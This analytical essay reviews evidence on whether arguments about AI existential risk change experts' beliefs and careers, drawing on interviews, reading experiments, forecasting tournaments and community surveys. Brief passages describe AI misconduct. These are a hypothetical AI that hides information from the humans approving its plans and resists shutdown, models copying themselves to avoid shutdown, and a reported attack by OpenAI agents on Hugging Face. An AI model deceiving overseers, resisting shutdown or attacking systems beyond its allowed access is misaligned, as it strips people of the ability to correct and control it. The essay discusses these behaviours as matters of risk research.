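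For the same reason, recruiters can't just borrow the campaigners' best message and explain extinction later. A software engineer drawn in by a message about employment would still need to be persuaded about extinction, and might feel misled, which was Zabel's complaint about introducing people to effective altruism first. Her suggestion avoids this because the people it attracts already know what they are being asked to prevent. Whether it attracts more people is still unknown. Rethink Priorities measured which wording people like, and the campaigners measured what people find compelling or might sign. None of them presented the danger to one group of engineers or biologists and the philosophy to another, then counted how many in each group applied for a job.

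## Do experts change their minds after hearing the arguments?

Machine-learning researchers are better placed than most outsiders to find flaws in the case for working on AI risk. Several teams have presented that case to researchers and skilled forecasters, for between five minutes and 80 hours. They argued that AI is dangerous, without telling participants how many lives an hour of work might save. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about whether experts accept that AI is dangerous, and only occasionally about what experts do in response.

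### An hour with an interviewer

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and early March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT appeared. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five on informal recommendation. Gates emailed them without prior contact and paid them for video calls of 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so it should not have drawn only people who already worried about AI safety. But few people replied, and Gates acknowledged that this tilted the sample towards friendly people.

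Gates presented two arguments and asked whether each was valid. The first was that a highly intelligent system will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such a system will have an incentive to stop people from switching it off or restricting it. In one interview, Gates illustrated this with an AI that runs a company and needs human approval for its plans. People keep rejecting them, so the AI starts leaving some information out of its memos. An AI could behave this way without a survival instinct if human control got in the way of its goal.

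Fifty-five of the researchers called the argument about resisting control valid at some point, 36 called it invalid, and six gave no clear answer. The 55 include 15 who also called it invalid at another point in the conversation, so that figure overstates support for the argument.

The objections were mostly practical. Many researchers expected engineers to solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, catch bad behaviour in testing, or avoid giving systems goals that cause trouble. Some pointed out that people don't reliably do what others intend either, and society copes. Seventeen thought people misusing AI was the bigger problem, and 11 thought AI less dangerous than other large-scale risks. About a fifth believed that humanity would never build AI general enough for these concerns to matter, usually because they didn't see how the systems of the day could lead to it. That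 objection has held up worst over time, and not everyone who raised it was firm even then. Of 30 people who said at some point that such AI would never arrive, nine also estimated when it might.

Accepting an argument made little difference to whether a researcher wanted to work on the problem. Of the 55 people who answered a question about this, 13 were potentially interested. Among the 50 who also gave a view on the argument about unintended goals, 68 per cent of those who accepted it did not want to work on alignment, compared with 69 per cent of those who rejected it. Gates tended to skip the question with sceptics, so the sceptics who answered may have been unusually open-minded. Still, the reasons people gave were consistent with this result. Those who said no had other research priorities and skills, or felt that somebody else should solve the problem. Nearly all of those who were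 interested said they would need to learn more, or would need incentives or a specific research question. Gates concluded in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that recruiters should bring researchers concrete problems close to their existing work, since few people want to restart their research from scratch.

### What they said five months later

In late July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51 per cent) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said it had caused them to take some new action at work. Gates found the first figure surprisingly high. Both figures are higher than one would expect from the New York students' clicks, and 15 per cent would be a remarkable result for an hour's conversation if the actions were substantial.

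Participants in the follow-up were not asked what actions they had taken, so reading a paper would count, as would starting a research project. They were also not asked which way their beliefs had moved. A researcher who decided that the case for AI risk was weaker than expected could truthfully report a lasting effect. People who had not accepted both arguments were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had, though some of them may just have found the conversation interesting.

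None of the 12 people who took a new action had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research; they had either said no or not answered the question. A quarter of those who said no later reported an action. At that rate, about three of the 11 interested people who replied would have reported one too. The chance that none would is about 4 per cent, so the result may be a coincidence, particularly since the analysts made a great many such comparisons. But this is one of the few cases where anyone recorded both what experts said they might do and what they later reported doing, and their stated interest did not predict whether they reported acting.

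### What they would rather read

Gates and a colleague also asked about 28 machine-learning researchers to go through about three and a half hours of introductory material on AI safety. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* ranks eight pieces by how much the researchers liked them, agreed with them and found them informative. *More is Different for AI*, a series by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, came first, followed by talks and essays by Gates, the language researcher Sam Bowman and others. Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard came second to last and Joe Carlsmith's talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI came last, although effective altruists tend to admire both.

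Participants complained about the philosophy, speculation and emphasis on fear in the pieces, and asked for empirical evidence and for authors who work on AI. These complaints are more informative than the exact ranking of the pieces. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 out of 7 for liking and Gates 5.4, but one reader calculated that this gap could easily be chance. Everyone also received the pieces in the same order and with the authors' names attached, and one piece was a talk by one of the people running the study.

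Another reader noticed that the two least popular pieces were perhaps the most direct about existential risk. The study did not measure whether any piece changed readers' beliefs, so a researcher could have enjoyed Steinhardt's piece without being persuaded, or disliked Carlsmith's and still been worried by it. A gentler introduction might also lead people into work that has little to do with existential risk. Someone else objected that the study assumed the arguments were correct and looked only for better ways to present them, when knowledgeable researchers might have good reasons to disagree.

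### Four readings, chosen at random

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came closer to testing whether arguments change experts' beliefs. (P(doom) is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short text, and rated the statements again. To write the statements, Field used an AI model to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews.

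A computer assigned each participant one of four texts at random:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on the difficulty of alignment;
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which mostly concerns other technologies;
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
- a *WIRED* news story about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the baseline.

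After reading, participants agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks are overstated and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither shift was large enough to rule out chance. The four texts had similar effects, so a scenario about superintelligence changed views about as much as a news story that never mentioned it. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it did not measurably change their views more than the others.

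Field takes this as a sign that experts hold robust worldviews and resist changing them, but the data can't support that much. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual shifts varied by around three-quarters of a point, which is a guess, a text would have had to shift opinion by nearly half a point more than the news story did, on a five-point scale, for the difference to stand out from chance. It would be surprising if five minutes' reading moved anyone with a settled opinion that far. The study rules out a dramatic effect but not a modest one.

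Some participants' written comments suggest firm views. One participant dismissed a reading as naive extrapolation from a graph, and added that if trends predicted the future, the participant would have become very rich by investing in the stock market.

Before reading anything, 77 per cent of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but someone who holds both is unlikely to leave a job over AI risk.

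### Eighty hours of argument

Five minutes may be too short to change someone's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a much longer test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions) and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The AI experts thought extinction from AI this century was far more likely than the superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much.

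Scott Alexander suggested in July 2023 that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough to absorb them. The institute had already run a project on AI alone that April and May, with 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. Over eight weeks the participants read, debated online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant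 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

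The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, nearly all because the concerned group's median estimate fell. It is not clear that the sceptics caused this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. In a group of 11, the median is the sixth-highest estimate, so it can also stay the same when other people change theirs.

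These differences greatly affect the cost-effectiveness argument. If the $375 calculation keeps its assumption that $3 billion removes 1 per cent of the risk, saving a life costs about $31,000 using the sceptics' final estimate, far more than with malaria nets, and about $190 using the concerned group's. After eight weeks of debate, a sceptic and a concerned participant could agree on every other step and still recommend different careers, at least if they counted only people alive today.

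Many of the sceptics did not find their own estimates reassuring. One called a 1 per cent risk high, and another thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance. So people can disagree widely about the probability and still agree that somebody should act. The project did not ask the sceptics whether they should act themselves.

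### What would have moved them

Participants also searched for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average.

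They give an example of how little a fairly informative crux can change a sceptic's estimate. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent thinks some event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If it happens, her risk estimate rises to 3.4 per cent, and if it doesn't, it falls to 0.4 per cent. Tripling an estimate is a large change of mind by most standards, but her risk estimate would still be far below 20 per cent.

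The sceptics said they would respond much more to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theory. Three years later, an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face. Asking the same 11 people again now would be an easy way to find out whether the incident changed their minds.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These questions covered AI benchmarks, weapons and energy. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. But across all 38 questions, the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate.

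Sceptics who expected slow progress have some reason to revise their views, but the record doesn't show that the concerned side is right about extinction. The two groups often agreed about the near future of AI while disagreeing about where it would lead. We can't judge which group is right about the next 75 years from an outcome that both expected or both missed.

### Warm words from officials

Some advocates report a much better reception. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people respond well when advocates say plainly what they believe, and cites the endorsements he and Yudkowsky collected for their forthcoming book. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. Nearly all the public figures with whom they had a slight personal connection,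 such as a friend of a friend, thought the subject important, and most endorsed the book.

Five out of seven is impressive for a book that predicts human extinction, and Soares is unusually open about the responses he left out. Famous people he emailed cold seldom replied. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment publicly, though some of the officials praised the book in private. He tried to keep a table of all the approaches, but it "quickly devolved into chaos", and he says he may have forgotten some failures. The post ends by asking readers to pre-order the book, so he had a reason to report enthusiasm.

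The endorsements are even weaker evidence about careers, because writing a sentence for a book jacket takes an afternoon, and the people who mostly declined to comment include those who could do the research. Soares also describes a dinner where an elected official said, unprompted, that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, starting within as little as three years. The story suggests that advocates underestimate how worried some politicians already are, but it isn't a case of persuasion, because the official believed this before anyone at the table argued for it.

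A friend of Soares helped draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. The friend thought a milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill failed because nobody had told politicians it was about extinction, and they took it for ordinary regulation of a young industry. Soares concedes that the veto fitted both explanations. The later endorsements made the friend slightly less sure, but not convinced that a blunter bill would have done better in 2023.

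One exchange under the post is relevant to the cost-effectiveness argument. A commenter warned that people often hear that they should take some tiny chance seriously because the consequences would be huge, and have learned to ignore this argument. Soares agreed that making it does damage, and blamed advocates who think the danger is substantial but argue from a small probability because it sounds more moderate. Another commenter thought it was a mistake to present contentious claims as obvious, because listeners then feel they can't say they disagree.

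### Why don't experts move?

An expert who hears the arguments and doesn't change their mind may have found them weak, may hold firm views about how the world works, or may lack the background to follow them. Advocates tend to favour the last explanation, which implies no fault in their arguments.

Field offers some support for it. Experts who knew less about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, were more likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, though the correlation is weak (−0.23). Of the experts surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard of the term or knew only the name. (The abstract gives the share who had heard of it as 21 per cent, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) The safety researchers in the sample could account for a good part of the correlation, because they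 know the vocabulary and worry far more than the rest. There were probably only seven or eight of them, judging by how the percentages divide. People who worry about AI also have more reason to read about alignment, so the concern may come before the knowledge.

Ignorance of the arguments is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' scepticism, because after a median of 80 hours the sceptics could summarise the other side's arguments well. The ten self-described experts at Nate Soares's Harvard talk also didn't move towards his view, though ten people are too few to show much.

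The remaining explanations are a weak argument or firm prior views. The small movement in 2023 doesn't show which is right, because the concerned group was hardly more persuaded by the sceptics. If small movement meant a weak argument, both sides' arguments were weak. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute more of the disagreement to starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as ours, has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps, and they had a point. If five independent steps are each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all of them are true is only about a third, although a catastrophe could also happen in a way the argument leaves out.

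Scholars in other fields rarely convert each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked academics who had run joint studies with their opponents whether anybody's beliefs had shifted. About 34 per cent said yes, 24 per cent said no, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. In any discipline, it would be unusual for a professor to abandon a position after one conversation with an advocate.

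A better study would recruit researchers with no settled view, since their priors are least likely to outweigh the argument. Half could take a course of perhaps 20 hours on AI risk and half an equally long course on another topic, with the best objections included in both. If the researchers lack background, those on the AI course should become more concerned, and those who understood it best should change their views most. If the argument is weak, those who understood it best should be the least persuaded. The study could test for firm priors by including committed sceptics. If firm priors are the obstacle, sceptics who pass a test of understanding should still barely change their views until something happens in the world. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts disagreements into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises, and the study could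 use these categories to record which beliefs changed. A belief about whether complex systems tend to run out of control may take years of evidence to shift, whereas a course can correct a definition in an afternoon.

The researchers would also have to check what participants were working on a year later and compare the two groups. The 12 people who took new actions after Gates's interviews had no comparison group, and some might have done the same things without the interview. Programmes that recruit researchers could run this kind of trial more easily than anyone else, because they already have more applicants than places.

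## How did the people who now work on existential risk come to it?

The experiments so far began with people who had just heard an argument, and most followed them only briefly. In surveys of the field, people who took up the work, or at least joined the movement behind much of it, recall what led them there.

Rethink Priorities regularly surveys effective altruists, whichever cause they favour and whether or not they have changed jobs. Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the recruitment, has twice surveyed a smaller group of people who work on long-term risks or seem likely to.

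### Friends, websites and books

In the 2024 round of the wider survey, 17.9 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 15.8 per cent from 80,000 Hours, and 12.7 per cent from a book, article or blog post. *EA Survey 2022* reported shares of 22.6, 13.5 and 13.1 per cent. The most common books in 2024 were William MacAskill's *Doing Good Better* and Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*. Both are about doing more good with one's money and career, not mainly about extinction.

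*A taxonomy of EA origin stories*, which sorts the answers to an earlier survey, points out that friends persuaded some people, while others already held the ideas and only learned from a friend that those ideas had a name. Only the first group changed their minds, although an advocate would like to count both as successes.

Rethink Priorities also asked respondents what had been important in getting them involved, and let them choose several answers. In 2024, 59.2 per cent chose 80,000 Hours, 45 per cent chose personal contact with effective altruists, and 34.2 per cent chose GiveWell. Among highly engaged respondents, 60.9 per cent chose personal contact, compared with 26.5 per cent of the less engaged. Friends may make people more engaged, but people who go to more meetings also make more friends there.

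The figure for 80,000 Hours is probably too high, because 18.5 per cent of respondents had reached the survey through that organisation. Without them, the share who called 80,000 Hours important falls to 53.2 per cent, which still puts it first.

The researchers then read 1,196 descriptions of how people had first heard of the movement. In 31.2 per cent of cases, somebody had set out to tell them about it, for example through an advertisement or a student group. Another 24 per cent had come across something effective altruists had made, such as a careers page found by searching. The remaining 44.8 per cent involved neither kind of outreach, though many of those people heard from a friend whom outreach may have reached.

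### The people a funder wanted to copy

Open Philanthropy's survey comes closer to covering the people who now work on existential risk. The foundation ran it from September to November 2020 to help decide which recruitment efforts to fund. Its staff asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to suggest people whose careers looked especially valuable, then invited 242 of those people. Open Philanthropy paid $200 for a questionnaire that took about three hours, and 217 people completed it. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

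The 217 respondents in Rose (2021), *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, were unusual people. Of these, 61 per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities, and 39 per cent had a doctorate or were working towards one. The median respondent had first met effective altruism or a related set of ideas at age 20. Another person played some part in that first encounter in 36 per cent of cases, but no individual had introduced more than two respondents.

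The central question was why respondents could be expected to do more good than people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as their siblings or classmates. Respondents wrote down every reason they could think of and picked the four most important. This produced 867 answers, ranging from conversations with a named friend to medical school. Slightly under half clearly had to do with effective altruism or neighbouring communities. Many of the rest were things no recruiter can supply, such as a supportive family or a generally altruistic outlook.

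About 38 per cent of the answers named a particular person, organisation, piece of writing or meeting place. In those answers, organisations received roughly 40 per cent of the credit, people 30 per cent, writing 15 per cent, and groups and online forums 10 per cent. People received about twice as much credit as writing, though this may partly reflect arguments made in conversation. A friend can also answer objections, offer an introduction or mention a job.

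The results depended heavily on how Open Philanthropy asked. Later in the questionnaire, respondents rated each of 34 possible influences on a list. Open Philanthropy came first or second on the measures based on that list, but 13th or 15th when respondents had to name influences unprompted. It suggested that readers should perhaps mostly ignore its ranking, because it could see who had given each answer and people may have credited it for projects it had only funded. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth also contradicted themselves by choosing an organisation, book or forum from the list over one they had earlier put among their top four influences of any kind.

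The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a similar survey in 2023. The 329 respondents were again a mix of people working on catastrophic risks and people who seemed likely to. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal reports the influences that respondents most often put in their top four when they weren't given a list to choose from. The table shows the main ones.

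| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |

Bergal, who works on the team that makes these grants, reports that 60 per cent of respondents named at least one project the team was funding. She offers this as evidence that such work changes careers. It may well do so, but her team chose the respondents, and it is more likely to know people who have taken part in projects it funds.

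The table lists the sources people named, but not the arguments they encountered there. Someone who answered "university group" might have been in one that compared charities or one that read about AI. The authors people named provide a rough clue. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord, whose best-known work in this field concerns the danger, have 61 mentions in total, while MacAskill and Singer, who are better known for arguing about how to do good, have 31. (Some people may have named more than one author.) But 80,000 Hours, which compares causes as part of its work, has 66. Many of these people had evidently encountered the cost-effectiveness argument, but their answers don't show how often it was what convinced them.

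### From malaria nets to AI

If comparing causes redirects people, some effective altruists should have started with one cause and moved to another. The group's priorities have shifted considerably. Global poverty dominated the early surveys, but by 2024 AI risk ranked about level with global health and poverty at the top, according to *EA Survey 2024 cause prioritization*. That year's survey had roughly 1,850 respondents, according to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*

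An average can move without anyone changing their mind, though. If 80 people in a movement of 100 put poverty first and 20 put AI first, and 60 newcomers then join because they are already worried about AI, each cause has 80 supporters. The average also shifts towards AI if people who favour poverty leave or stop answering surveys.

Support for long-term causes also rises with involvement. Moss and Schmiess found this in the 2020 round, and Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 cause prioritization* reports that more involved groups gave lower priority to global poverty and climate change. Years of discussion may persuade people, but it is equally possible that those who aren't persuaded lose interest, or that a movement whose jobs are increasingly in AI keeps the members who want those jobs. Rethink Priorities warned against reading too much into the relationship because its measures of people's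 priorities are imperfect.

*EA Survey* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) gives more direct evidence of what drew people in. In 2023 it asked effective altruists whether they would still have got involved if the movement had supported different causes from those that interested them most at the time. Of those asked, 57.2 per cent thought it at least probable that they would have, and 31.5 per cent thought it more likely that they would not. So most members believe that something other than their favourite cause attracted them, perhaps the method, the company or a general wish to do good. One would expect such people to switch causes if a comparison favoured a new one. But members were guessing about their past selves, and by then they had good reason to feel loyal to the movement as a whole.

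Bergal's post also includes eight career stories, summarised by an AI model. Two of them involve a clear change of cause. Ryan was a climate activist, then modelled nuclear winter during a physics doctorate. He turned to AI after reading *The Precipice*, Ord's book on existential risk, and now helps lead a training programme for AI safety researchers. Aric found GiveWell in his late teens by searching online for the most effective charities. Years later he attended a workshop on AI risk and became persuaded that the problem was serious. He now works on videos for 80,000 Hours.

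Two others, Rachel and Catherine, came in through effective altruism more generally. Catherine became interested in AI safety by arguing about it with friends from a university group. The other four came to the idea before they had much of a career to leave. Max and Adam had believed since they were young that very advanced AI could be dangerous or would need careful handling, and Marius and Gabe each received a book about existential risk when they arrived at university. Bergal picked the stories, so a proportion such as two out of eight can't be used to estimate how common each route is.

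In these accounts, an interest in doing good effectively came before work on AI risk. Aric was looking for the most effective charity before anyone told him about AI, and Ryan was already helping to run an effective altruism group. The founders of 80,000 Hours also began by comparing ways to do good, and many of Zabel's colleagues came to AI through effective altruism.

Ryan's and Aric's stories are the closest thing to direct evidence that comparing causes redirects careers, but both had already agreed to choose their work that way. A nurse who went into nursing because her mother was ill would have to accept two claims before retraining in biosecurity: that she should choose her work by how much good it does compared with everything else she might do, and that biosecurity would do the most good. Ryan and Aric only had to be persuaded of the second. Their stories don't show how many people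 would accept the first, and the donation experiments suggest that many wouldn't.

### The readers who did nothing

None of these surveys can show what share of people the argument persuades, because they go only to people who are in the field. Suppose 2,000 people work on existential risk and 1,200 of them credit the same book. The survey result would be 60 per cent whether 5,000 people had read the book or 500,000. But 24 per cent of readers would have joined the field in the first case, and only 0.24 per cent in the second.

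Even the 0.24 per cent overstates the book's effect. If half of the 1,200 would have joined anyway, perhaps because they bought the book when they were already worried about AI, it recruited 600 people, or 0.12 per cent of its readers. Those readers also chose the book, so giving 10,000 copies to strangers at railway stations should produce fewer than 12 recruits.

Even a rate that low could be valuable, since 600 extra people is a lot in a field of 2,000. But it would be a poor basis for telling an advocate that the argument usually works, or for predicting what a particular listener will do.

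The real surveys have the same gap. Rose acknowledged that the 2020 survey consisted mainly of success stories and captured very little about people who started towards this work and turned away, or who might have started under other conditions. It also misses anyone who found the ideas repellent and left at once. For nearly all the influences listed, fewer than a tenth of the effects people reported were harmful, but this is not very reassuring given who is missing from the survey.

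The routes are also hard to compare. University groups had 82 mentions in 2023 and 80,000 Hours had 66, but a student group may have a few dozen members, while a website can have a very large number of visitors. Without knowing how many people each route reached, we can't tell which recruits a larger share of them.

People may also misremember how they came to these ideas. When the 2020 respondents were asked the best age for them to have first heard about the ideas, the median answer was 16, four years younger than the median age at which they did. Open Philanthropy took this as a reason to reach people at school, but noted that respondents might remember their younger selves as more sympathetic than they were. The same kind of error would lead people to remember being convinced by a book that may have put into words something they already half believed.

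Open Philanthropy also asked respondents to imagine people very like themselves who hadn't yet encountered the ideas, and to suggest how to reach them. The advice from the 126 who replied again varied widely, and no single method stood out.

### ChatGPT, salaries and the growth of the field

The field has grown quickly, which advocates could take as a sign that arguments about existential risk persuade people. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017 and more than a thousand did in 2025. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* gives a more detailed count, in full-time equivalents.

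| Type of AI safety work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Non-technical work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

The author compiled these estimates from lists of organisations and conceded that some organisations were missing. Definitions also differ, since the estimate of 600 technical researchers is well below the roughly 1,000 that 80,000 Hours gives elsewhere.

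The table roughly covers the years since ChatGPT's release. If "a few dozen" in 2017 means about 40 people, the field grew by nearly 60 per cent a year up to 2022 and by 40 per cent a year afterwards. Percentage growth slowed after chatbots became famous, but the number of workers added each year rose from about 70 to more than 230. The two measures differ because a field of 40 people can double by hiring 40 more, while a larger field needs more hires to grow at the same rate. Neither measure shows what caused the growth.

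The early growth at least shows that the field could attract people before the public had heard much about the danger. Later, non-technical work grew fivefold while technical research doubled, perhaps because governments became far more interested in AI policy after ChatGPT. But some of the difference could come from better counting, since a list that starts with researchers is more likely to miss a policy institute than a research laboratory.

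80,000 Hours credits the rise of large language models with some of the growth, but believes the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment. It cites the 60 per cent figure from Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey as evidence. The survey's timing makes it a poor test of this. Open Philanthropy found in 2020 that two to four years often passed between people hearing of these ideas and becoming involved enough for its advisers to notice. If the delay was similar in 2023, most respondents had first heard of the ideas well before ChatGPT, and the people ChatGPT drew in were still becoming involved.

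The effects of events and arguments are also hard to separate in one person's life. Adam, one of the people in Bergal's post, had long thought superintelligence would be frightening but did not expect it in his lifetime. At university he joined a reading group on AI safety, where he liked the people and made most of his close friends. Meanwhile, language models kept improving, and he became more convinced that the problem was urgent. He then met a researcher at a retreat, applied to a training programme and stayed in the field. If any one of these influences had been missing, his career might have gone differently.

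One effect of publicity is clear in the surveys, though it concerns effective altruism as a whole. Only about 3 per cent of respondents who joined before 2017 had first heard of it on a podcast, according to Open Philanthropy, which compared its own results with those of Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* reports a share of 15.2 per cent among those who joined in 2020, and about 59 per cent of the podcast mentions were of Sam Harris. That year Harris interviewed MacAskill and publicly pledged to give part of his income to effective charities. If the 59 per cent holds for the newcomers of 2020, he introduced about 9 per cent of them to effective altruism. These listeners heard an argument, but they heard it then because Harris had taken it up and had a large audience.

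In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an event more alarming than a chatbot's release and directly relevant to existential risk. These counts stop in 2025, and with a delay of two to four years, a survey of established workers might not show the attack's effect until 2028 or later. An experienced security engineer could enter the field much sooner than a student.

Application numbers change sooner than headcounts, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison. In the months before the attack, 80,000 Hours described a three-month policy fellowship at the institute IAPS that had drawn thousands of applications in one round. Many people were willing to try the work, but to learn what had moved them, we would need the totals for earlier rounds and any changes in the stipend, the advertising and the market for other graduate jobs. We would need the same information to explain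 any surge in applications after July.

The field's headcount also depends on pay and openings, because it counts only jobs that somebody has funded and filled. If a donor doubles the money for salaries, the field can grow even if nobody new finds the argument convincing, but it can't grow without money to hire people, however many are convinced. Bergal's team alone gave away more than $150 million in 2025. 80,000 Hours says many organisations in its part of the field pay about as much as similar private-sector jobs, so people can enter without much sacrifice or conviction.

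There seem to be more beginners than jobs. Two organisations that train newcomers estimate that around 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and another 300 or so will complete fellowships in other kinds of work. Together that is about twice the field's staff in 2025. In interviews, founders and hiring managers have also said that there are too few senior people to supervise the talented juniors who are arriving. Staff growth, whether slow or fast, is therefore weak evidence of how well the argument persuades people, because it may only reflect how many supervisors have been hired.

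Thousands of people applied for the IAPS fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. 80,000 Hours counts recruiting and training among the most valuable work in AI safety because each recruit multiplies the recruiter's impact. This is the cost-effectiveness argument again, now made to people who already accept that AI risk matters, and most of those with the right skills still choose research or policy. They may doubt the claim. They may also notice, as 80,000 Hours admits, that the job looks less impressive on a CV outside the field and that technical roles usually pay more.

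## How many people change careers after courses, advice or campaigns?

80,000 Hours has counted the careers it changes since at least 2013, and its totals have always depended on what it treats as a change. By December 2013 it had found 107 "significant plan changes", which its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) defined as a 20 per cent shift in someone's plans that 80,000 Hours had plausibly caused. By the end of 2015 the total was 453. Its *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) required people to say that the organisation had caused them to change the career they intended to pursue, in a way they thought would increase their impact. Because the definition covered intentions, a law student who now planned to become an economist could count before starting either job.

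80,000 Hours learned of these changes mainly from people who chose to report them. Its *End of year update on plan changes* lists feedback forms, emails to a few users, and a website survey that 5 to 10 people filled in each week. For the annual survey in *We've caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), it offered one respondent a $200 prize. Of the 218 people who replied, 85 (39 per cent) said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their career plans significantly. But the website had about 149,000 visitors in 2014, or roughly 1,750 for each person who said yes.

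Many of the early changes also had nothing to do with existential risk. 80,000 Hours began scoring each change in late 2015, giving it 0.1, 1 or 10 depending on how much extra good it expected. Its example of a typical 1 was someone who had pledged to donate part of their income, or who planned to take a medium-income job in order to give money away. Its example of a typical 10 was someone who had moved to a highly effective organisation such as GiveWell or become a major donor.

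A closer look suggested that the scores were too high. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, contacted some of the people behind the top-rated changes in the 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some credited 80,000 Hours with a much smaller role than it had claimed. She estimated that the review had overstated 80,000 Hours' impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours concedes that it had been "overly credulous" about how easy it is to change someone's career, especially for people with ties to effective altruism, whose friends in the movement might have helped them move anyway. Five changes that had scored 100 or more (the scale had grown by then) did not meet the new standard.

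Even Cotra's check relied on what recruits said about their own alternative lives, so the remaining half of the effect is not secure either.

Since then 80,000 Hours has used a stricter test. In its 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said it had increased their impact. It counted 266 of them as having changed course, because they had taken a different job or graduate degree and there was at least a 30 per cent chance that they wouldn't have done so without it. If all 266 were exactly at that threshold, the organisation would have caused about 80 changes across all the causes it covers. 80,000 Hours also reports that 59 per cent of respondents said the Centre for Effective Altruism had influenced their career plans, so other groups could claim some of the same people.

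Staff also held in-depth interviews with the people who had made the most valuable career changes, but they last analysed such cases in 2020. In a discussion of 80,000 Hours' review of 2021 and 2022, the former head of impact evaluation said that this measure took hundreds of hours to produce and lagged by years. Raters disagreed with one another and with their own earlier ratings, and interviewees may have wanted to please the staff questioning them. Donors gave the resulting cost-effectiveness figures little weight or preferred to do their own analysis.

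### What 80,000 Hours reports now

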